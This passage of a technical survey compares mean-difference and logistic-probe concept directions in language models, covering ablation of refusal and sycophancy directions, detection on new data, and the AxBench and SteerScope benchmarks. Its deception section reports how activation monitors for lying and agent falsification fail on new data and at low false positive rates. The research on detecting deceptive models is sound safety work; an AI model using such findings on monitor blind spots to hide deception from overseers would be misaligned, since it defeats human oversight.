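The results are less one-sided in another independent forum post, which removed mean-difference and cross-validated logistic-probe directions in four model families and counted how often the models still showed refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both directions could usually detect and steer the behaviours, but removing them gave mixed results. In Llama 3, removing either direction worked for refusal, but only removing the mean difference worked for sycophancy. For refusal in Gemma 2, only removing the probe direction worked, and removing the mean difference made refusals 3 percentage points more common. In Mistral 7B, removing the mean difference failed, and removing the probe direction failed at three of four training checkpoints.

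The post attributes the failures of the mean difference to confounds, such as formality or length, that differ between the two sets of prompts. A small example shows how this could happen despite the LEACE theorem. Suppose the first coordinate controls the behaviour, the second measures formality, and the mean difference is $(1,5)$. Ablating this direction makes the class averages equal on the texts used to find it. But a new text at $(1,0)$, with the behaviour and no extra formality, moves to about $(0.96,-0.19)$ and keeps almost all of the signal that controls the behaviour.

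In Gemma 2, first removing the direction of largest within-class variation made the ablation work, but the same correction weakened the result for refusal in Llama 3. The post proposes a rule for when to apply the correction, but its author fitted the threshold to the same data and doubts that it will transfer.

Probe directions may also fail at removal because they are poorly estimated. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split its data in half and fitted directions to each half for a behaviour it calls derailing. The two mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the two directions from a regularised method that classified about equally well. Ablating the mean difference removed most of the derailments, leaving 9 in one test and 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most answers but preserved the behaviour.

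Removing a direction may have no effect even when the direction detects a concept with statistical significance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this in three models by ablating directions for capitulation, which is when a model gives up its answer. Removing the directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score above which removal has an effect.

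### Backup routes

A model may keep a behaviour after ablation because its other parts compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary training text, though the repair was incomplete and its size varied.

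Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is not a backup that switches on after damage. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through neutral ($\lambda=0$) to that of the opposite answer ($\lambda=-1$). The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

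$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which are counterweights that respond to the main signal by opposing it. Suppose the main neurons add 5 to the score for the right verdict and a counterweight's response subtracts 2. Neutralising the main signal removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3, and the ablation understates the main neurons' contribution. The experiment concerns individual components rather than concept directions, but later layers can respond in the same way when an ablation removes a direction from the residual stream.

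Information can also remain at other tokens or reappear at later layers. *LEACE* therefore edits every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B in this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A method that ignores correlations between coordinates, as a plain projection does, raised it to 3.24. Someone using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

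## Detecting a concept, and detecting it on new data

A logistic probe's main disadvantages compared with the mean difference are that it has a penalty to tune and may fit details of the training texts that later texts don't share. On texts similar to the training set, the probe is usually still the better choice. The best detectors that Sadeghi and Becker found along their family of directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On other kinds of text, the probe's advantage often shrinks, and sometimes the mean difference detects the concept better.

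### Texts like the training set

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on six data sets and six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. RAPTOR is a logistic probe whose penalty they tune on validation data separately for each model, layer and concept. The table gives average test accuracy over the 36 combinations of model and data set.

| Detector | Average over all layers | Best layer |
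|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Logistic probe, tuned penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% |

At the best layer, most of the probe's advantage comes from tuning. With a fixed penalty, the probe was only 0.9 points more accurate than the mean difference on average, and it was less accurate on the Common data set in all six models. The tuned probe's advantage also depends on the concept. For true and false statements about cities, both methods were at least 97.9 per cent accurate in every model. For sarcasm, the tuned probe was 3.6 to 8.2 points better. Part of the gap may come from the threshold rather than the direction, because Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and set the mean difference's threshold halfway between the class averages.

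Detectors called "linear probes" differ widely in quality. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUROC over 12 classification tasks of 0.814 for its own linear probe and 0.944 for logistic regression, the latter using results from an earlier paper. A probe that also learns how much weight to give each token reached 0.975.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the discriminant's gain over the mean difference came almost entirely from difficult concepts. With 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, its AUROC was 0.002 higher in 54 easy cases and 0.117 higher in 22 hard ones. Logistic regression gave nearly the same results. In some cases where the mean difference did badly, logistic regression did as well as usual, so a linear detector could detect the concept, but not along the line between the class averages.

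Image models show a similar advantage for trained classifiers. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) computed concept directions from the final activations of three vision models, usually with 500 images that show the concept and 500 that don't. These models summarise the whole image in one vector, so there is no token to choose. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between the classes, separated the concepts best. But projecting out its direction caused *collateral damage*, a change in the model's performance on images without the concept. Directions from sparse autoencoders often caused less.

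Two other methods in that benchmark, FastCAV and PatCAV, give the mean difference under different names. FastCAV subtracts the average of all images, $\mu$, from the average of the positive ones, $\mu_+$. PatCAV uses the pattern formula of Haufe and colleagues with the label $y$ as the signal. If a share $\pi$ of the images is positive, then

$$\mu_+-\mu=(1-\pi)\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\text{Cov}(h,y)}{\text{Var}(y)}=\delta .$$

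Agreement among the three methods is therefore no evidence that the mean difference is reliable.

### When the nuisance variation changes

A classifier that corrects for covariance relies on new texts varying in the same way as the training texts. Suppose that in the new texts the class averages lie $\delta'$ apart and the within-class covariance is $\Sigma'$. For a direction $w$ from the old texts, the earlier formula for Gaussian classes then becomes

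$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta'}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma' w}}\right).$$

The discriminant maximises this expression for the old $\delta$ and $\Sigma$, but the value may be low for the new ones. The earlier film-review example shows that the new value depends heavily on what has changed. In that example, length raises both coordinates and the mean difference is $(2,0)$. The discriminant subtracts 8/9 of the second coordinate from the first to cancel the effect of length.

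| New reviews | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training reviews | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Second coordinate varies as much as before, but independently of length | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Length raises the first coordinate and lowers the second | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Favourable reviews are shorter | 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the second row, subtracting the second coordinate only adds noise, and in the third it nearly doubles the effect of length. The mean difference ignores that coordinate, so neither change affects it. In the last row, the length term averages −1 for favourable reviews and 1 for unfavourable ones, which exactly cancels the sentiment difference in the first coordinate. The mean difference is then no better than guessing, while the discriminant still removes most of the effect of length. So correcting for covariance can help on new data if a nuisance property only becomes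 more or less common in one class, but it does harm if the activations encode that property differently from before.

Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same data set as the training statements. For other data sets they use the plain mean difference.

A method with fewer fitted quantities also has an advantage when data are scarce. The mean difference needs only two averages. A classifier also has to learn which coordinates cancel each other's variation, and in a small sample some of them cancel only by chance. A penalty limits how much these chance patterns affect the classifier. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues removed a random fifth of the training and validation texts, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times. The median cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for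 the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with a fixed penalty. The mean difference was more stable on average than either, but the tuned probe still classified better.

### True statements on new subjects and in new styles

Marks and Tegmark trained detectors on statements about cities or comparisons of numbers, and tested them on all their other data sets, which include translations, claims about companies and statements joined by "and" or "or". Besides logistic regression and the mean difference, they tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates pairs of opposite statements without using labels for which is true. The mean difference was less accurate than the other two methods in LLaMA-2-7B, but all three were about equally accurate in the 13B and 70B models. In these larger models, for example, each method trained on comparisons of numbers labelled more than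 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly.

The 7B model's activations for the number comparisons cluster by superficial properties, such as whether the word "eighty" occurs. This may explain why the mean difference is weak there, since a classifier can give less weight to properties that vary so widely.

Adding opposite statements to the training data made the detectors more accurate on other data sets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain one feature $f^+$ for truth and another, $f^-$, for something like close association. Adding "not" to a statement about Paris and France reverses its truth but leaves the association between the two names unchanged. If the two features have the same strengths $a$ and $b$ in both sets, the mean differences are

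$$\delta_{\text{plain}}=a f^+ + b f^-,\qquad \delta_{\text{negated}}=a f^+ - b f^- .$$

Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of statement gives the average of their directions, $a f^+$, and the association cancels. For plain city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability the 70B model assigns is 0.85. For negated city statements, it is −0.63. A detector trained only on the plain statements can therefore do well by recognising probable text. For cities, most of the improvement came from adding negated translation statements, which also contain the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although most of the test statements resemble neither.

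Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles while keeping the facts the same. They trained detectors to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. The figures are averages over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

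| Style of the test questions | Mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Patient | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Colloquial | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.673 |
| All four | 0.724 | 0.721 |

The mean difference and the probe tied overall, but the mean difference did better on clinical notes in all four models. These notes consist of abbreviations and sentence fragments, and were the hardest style for the probe. On questions held out from both detectors in every style, the mean difference led by 0.07. The probe's lead on textbook questions may be slightly overstated, since Mishra and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on those same test questions.

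They suspect that the probe's penalty made it rely too much on the textbook style. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because a stronger penalty moves a probe's direction closer to the mean difference. The penalty was more likely too weak, but they didn't vary its strength.

Changing the source of the questions lowered the probe's AUROC more than changing their style did. The AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.215 (from 0.776 to 0.561) on questions from an Indian entrance exam. Rewriting the Indian questions in the format of the training questions did not help. Mishra and colleagues did not report how well the mean difference performed when the source changed.

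### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. To find a deception direction, they gave the model true facts under a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. For high stakes, they used artificial user messages about serious and trivial situations. For sycophancy, they compared replies that accept a professor's false claim with replies that don't. They read the activations either at the last relevant token or at all relevant tokens, averaging the scores in the second case. The table shows the AUROC on data sets other than the training data.

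| Test data | Mean difference, all tokens | Logistic, all tokens | Mean difference, last token | Logistic, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.818 |
| Deception: Roleplaying | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| High stakes: Anthropic-HH | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

The logistic probe did better on three of the four data sets with all tokens, but the mean difference did better on three and tied on the fourth with the last token. Neither method is the better detector overall, and the choice of tokens changed the results about as much as the choice of method. The last token works best for sycophancy because the replies follow a template and differ mainly at the end.

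Detection depended most on how similar the test data were to the training data. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions differ. In Roleplaying, the answers differ, and every detector did much worse. AI Liar has only 54 examples, so the small difference between its two best scores means little. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer where the mean difference detected the behaviour best, which slightly favours that method.

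Larger models may be easier to monitor. For Anthropic-HH, a set of real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUROC of about 0.96 from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which used Llama 3.3 70B and a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. Their own version of that probe reached 0.755 in the 8B model. The 2025 paper tested several ways of combining tokens, all with trained probes, so it doesn't compare trained probes with the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio also describe an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that made that comparison for deception in the 70B model. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods did about equally well at distinguishing them from honest responses.

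A harder test is Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open models. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors on a separate collection of lies and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. In Convincing Game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself. In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender. In the two harm-pressure sets, which concern hazardous knowledge, it either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. Each cell gives the AUROC of the logistic probe, then that of the mean difference.

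| Test data | Mistral 24B, a fifth of the way through | Mistral 24B, two thirds | Gemma 2 27B, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| Harm pressure, wrong choice | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.37 |

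The logistic probe's advantage comes almost entirely from the Convincing Game set. On the other three sets, both methods average an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features did no better overall. Reversing the direction would turn an AUROC of 0.14 into 0.86, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of that kind of lie.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty with denied knowledge. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this set, 125 are claims not to know the answer. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A detector can therefore do very well or very badly depending on how it responds to such denials, without distinguishing a lie from an honest admission of ignorance.

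They also built a mean-difference direction from role-play, by having a model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting the average over 13 honest roles from the average over 12 deceptive ones. At the middle layer, this direction ranked lies better than logistic probes trained on a single data set did in three of four models, all but Qwen. But the two kinds of detector had different training data, so the result doesn't show that the mean difference is the better method. In Llama, with denied knowledge left out, a logistic probe trained on all the other data sets together had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the role-play direction.

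Al Zami and colleagues then looked only at replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest, and the role-play directions separated the two groups no better than random directions. They also tested a mean difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, with the same denial inserted after each. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. Both detectors subtract averages, so the improvement came from a better choice of what to compare.

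Several other studies of deception tried only trained probes. They show how hard detection on new data is, but not whether the mean difference would have done better:

- In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained and tested on the same data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten data sets.
- In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the average fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used for training to 0.67 on new types. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data made detection of new types slightly worse, while results on the training type kept improving.
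- In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new test sets. Probes trained on those sets, with only 100 dimensions of the activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the information, but the original probes had learned the wrong direction for it.

### False alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when a text's score exceeds a threshold, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that exceed it. If 100 of 100,000 messages are deceptive, a false positive rate of 1 per cent means 999 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can be very high even when few deceptive messages score above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

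In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 18.9 per cent of the falsifying runs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 56.8 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. If the scores in both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would detect about 71 per cent at the 1 per cent rate.

Bajwa and Poesio report the share of positive examples that each method caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate. On held-out high-stakes messages of the same kind as the training data, the logistic probe caught 86.2 per cent and the mean difference 39.8 per cent, although their AUROCs were 0.993 and 0.962. On real conversations, the shares fell to 5.1 and 2.3 per cent, and for Roleplaying they were 7.8 and 1.6 per cent. The mean difference did better on sycophancy in arithmetic, where it caught 20.0 per cent from the last token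 and the probe caught 5.2 per cent.

A detector set to catch more lies also produces more false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for Qwen models that caught 90 per cent of the lies in a new data set also flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful responses. In the experiments by Al Zami and colleagues, none of six detectors caught more than 47 per cent of the lies in any model when the threshold allowed 1 per cent of each data set's honest answers to be flagged.

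### Carrying a direction to another model

A direction found in one model means nothing in another until one knows how their activations correspond. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted a linear map from model A to model B, as well as a separate one from B to A:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b_{A\to B},\qquad h_A\approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B+b_{B\to A}.$$

As with a change of units, steering vectors and probes follow different rules. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so the offset cancels and the vector for model B is $M_{A\to B}\delta_A$. A probe has to give B's activations the scores that A's would have received. Substituting the second map into A's score gives

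$$w_A\cdot h_A\approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b_{B\to A})=(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B+\text{constant},$$

so the probe for B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, giving 12 comparisons. The probe carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) of the target model's own probe. The carried mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target's own steering effect at the same level of side effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

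These percentages overstate how well the probes carry over, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Suppose the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe has 0.90. The carried probe keeps $0.40/0.47$, or 85 per cent, of the above-chance AUROC. By the earlier formula for Gaussian classes, the distance between the class averages falls from 2.66 to 1.81 standard deviations, so 68 per cent of the separation remains. On this scale, Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent. They still did better than the carried steering vectors in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness.

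These figures measure only the mean difference's steering effect, so they are not evidence that it is a worse detector than a probe on another model. Part of the loss may also come from the maps, which explain 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about the concepts. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. The gap was wider for their third concept, "unknown". Carried probes kept 82 to 92 per cent of the separation, while carried mean differences kept 30 to 79 per cent of the increase in "I don't know" replies to questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

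## Benchmarks that test every method on the same concepts

Most of the steering experiments described so far cover a few concepts, such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and each group of researchers chose its own texts, layers and strengths. A benchmark fixes these choices for every method and tests many concepts. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, covers 500 concepts at each of four layers and compares all four kinds of direction with prompting and fine-tuning.

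### How AxBench builds its data

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website with short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the descriptions. Examples include "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", "References to rental services and associated equipment" and elements of C++ syntax.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 training texts, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer, even if the result wasn't fully coherent. The negative texts are the tested Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions, and every concept shares the same pool of them. This keeps the cost below one cent per concept, but the two classes differ in author and often in subject, so a mean difference computed from them includes some of the difference between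 GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's.

The test set for detection also contains *hard negatives*, texts that use a word related to the concept but in a different sense. For mathematical roots, a hard negative would be a text about tree roots. A detector that responds only to the word "root" will give such texts high scores.

### Equal scores in detection

A detector gives each token a score, and Wu and colleagues combine these into a score for the whole text. They define the text's score as the highest token score, but they mention the average in their results section. If a concept scores 10 on two tokens out of a hundred and 0 on the rest, the text scores 10 by the first method and 0.2 by the second. They presumably scored every detector the same way, but taking the highest score may not suit all of them equally, since a direction that is noisy on every token will more often produce a stray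 high value.

The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts at each layer. ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu and colleagues trained for detection and steering at the same time.

| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
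| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Optimised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

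The scores of the mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant differences. The test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words, without using activations, reaches 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of the positive texts. A harder test might separate the leading methods.

Wu and colleagues made the task harder by adding 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1 per cent of texts were positive. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged). Averaged over the four layers, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the mean difference, from 0.91 to 0.69 for the probe and from 0.74 to 0.28 for the SAE feature chosen by description. The mean difference scored higher than the probe at every layer. Bajwa and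 Poesio found the opposite for high-stakes messages, where the probe caught more than twice as many as the mean difference at a low false positive rate, so neither result settles which method is better when positive texts are rare.

### Unequal scores in steering

For the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection, in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

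$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but an overall score of 0, while ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. A method therefore gets no credit for filling an answer with the concept if the answer is gibberish or ignores the question. It gets none for leaving a good answer unchanged either.

The lowest score above zero is 1, which results when all three ratings are 1. If Wu and colleagues combine the ratings separately for each answer, an average of 0.239 means that between 12 and 24 per cent of the answers had no zero among their ratings.

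For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths, from 0.2 to 5 times the largest detection score. They choose the strength with the best overall score on five instructions and report its score on five others. This way, a method doesn't score poorly just because a single shared strength suits it badly, although a choice based on five ratings is noisy.

Prompting has no steering strength to choose. Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini write a prompt that tells the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and they put this prompt before the instruction.

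| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
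| SAE feature, chosen with training labels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Logistic probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Optimised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

The mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe, but less than half as high as ReFT-r1. The mean difference beat SAE features on 58.7 per cent of concepts, counting a tie as half a win, according to the results table (the text of the paper gives 61.6). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature descriptions account for some of the SAE features' low scores.

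### Why equally good detectors can steer differently

Two directions can detect a concept equally well but differ in how well they steer, as in the film-review example where length raises both coordinates. The mean difference there has an AUROC of 0.83, and the best classifier subtracts 8/9 of the second coordinate from the first. If one subtracts 16/9 instead, the variance of the scores within each class is 2.25, the same as when one ignores the second coordinate. The direction $(1,-16/9)$ therefore has the same AUROC as the mean difference. But a push of length 1 along it raises the sentiment coordinate by only 0.49, compared with 1 for the mean difference. To match the mean difference's effect on sentiment, the push has to be about twice as long, and it then lowers the length coordinate by 1.78. In AxBench, where the strength is free to vary, a method can make up for a badly aimed direction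 by pushing harder, but this reduces relevance and fluency.

Other rows of the two tables fit this account. Using the training labels to choose an SAE feature raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The first principal component, the direction along which the positive texts vary most, had an AUROC of 0.652 but steered marginally better than the probe.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings of the probe, ReFT-r1 and the optimised vector by how well they detected ten of the concepts. The mean difference has no such settings, so this choice could have held back only the trained methods. The range of strengths may also have put the probe at a disadvantage. A classifier gives little weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, so its largest score may be smaller than the mean difference's,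 which would make every push in the range shorter.

The most likely reason for the optimised vector's score of 0.026 is that the steering test scaled it badly. In training, the vector is added once, at its learned length. In the steering test, Wu and colleagues multiply it by a factor and by its largest detection score. The 14 strengths they test fall on both sides of the training strength only if that largest score lies between 0.2 and 5. They also scale every other direction to length 1 but not this one, so a long vector strengthens the push twice, through its own length and through its detection score. Their sample answer for this method is gibberish even at the weakest factor, 0.2. The score is therefore poor evidence that optimising a vector for the output produces a bad steering direction, and ReFT-r1's result is evidence against that conclusion.

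### SteerScope and the cost of steering

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, repeat the comparison with more methods and many more measures of side effects. Their suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, and a control that computes a mean difference after shuffling the labels. They again use 500 concepts from Neuronpedia and the same two Gemma 2 models, and steer at layer 20 for methods that use a single layer. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 contrast pairs for each concept, with both texts in a pair answering the same instruction. This removes the differences in author and subject that AxBench had between its positive and negative texts.

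Of the 15 measures, one is the rating for the concept, one concerns other languages and two concern the training data. The remaining eleven are side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of the answers
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and obedience to precise instructions, each from a standard test
- truthfulness on TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

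Yang and colleagues convert each change to a share of the measure's range and average them:

$$D(\alpha)=\frac1{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j},$$

where $x_j(\alpha)$ is the result on measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$ and $s_j$ is the width of its range. For measures on which a lower result is better, they reverse the sign. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range. Because gains count as negative losses, an improvement on one test can hide damage on another. Such gains do occur: some weak pushes improved the 2B model's answers to knowledge questions, and pushing the other way removed the improvement or made the answers worse.

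No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. A-PSR, which adds trained vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength to the activation, came closest to prompting in concept expression. On a scale of 0 to 2, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR beats prompting in both models under the AxBench formula, which counts only relevance and fluency as side effects.

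To check that this result did not depend on equal weights, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. When all weightings were equally likely, in at least 99.8 per cent of draws no rival both expressed the concept more strongly and did less damage than prompting. When the draws favoured weightings that concentrate on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the 2B model and 92 per cent for the 9B model. Another method may still suit someone who wants more of the concept and accepts the extra damage, because a prompt of this kind has one fixed strength.

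### The same methods in SteerScope

The next table shows how much each method raised the AxBench overall score above the unsteered model's score, for 50 text concepts. "Other languages" is the average over instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. RePS is a steering vector trained on preferences between two answers.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
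|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Optimised steering vector | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Logistic probe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

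These gains are not directly comparable with the AxBench scores. Yang and colleagues use one steering strength per method for all concepts, chosen on the evaluation data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The ranking of the methods is still informative. The mean difference again steers better than the probe and the SAE feature, and worse than ReFT-r1. The optimised vector, which scored 0.001 at layer 20 of the 2B model in AxBench, gains 0.36 at that layer here. It gains almost nothing in the 9B model, but Yang and colleagues trained it with the same settings in both models, so tuning may explain this result too.

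Yang and colleagues conclude that methods with a learned intervention tend to offer a better balance between effect and side effects than methods without any optimisation, such as the mean difference. They suggest that this is because training provides feedback about the task, whereas an average of activations does not constrain what the model writes. The probe does worse than the mean difference in both models, even though they classify it as an optimised method. This exception supports their explanation, because the probe is trained only on labels and activations.

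The separate ratings show the same advantage for ReFT-r1 in the 2B model. It raised the concept rating by 0.68 and lowered relevance by 0.32 and fluency by 0.21. The mean difference raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. In the 9B model, ReFT-r1 again raised the concept rating more than the mean difference did (1.24 compared with 0.46), but it also lowered relevance much more (0.91 compared with 0.38).

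When the instructions were in other languages, the concept usually still appeared, but the answers got worse. In the 2B model, the mean difference's effect on the concept rating stayed at 0.31, while the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Its overall gain fell by more than half. In the 9B model, the mean difference kept 88 per cent of its gain, and the probe's gain rose by 23 per cent, though from a lower level. Prompting kept at least 95 per cent of its gain in both models.

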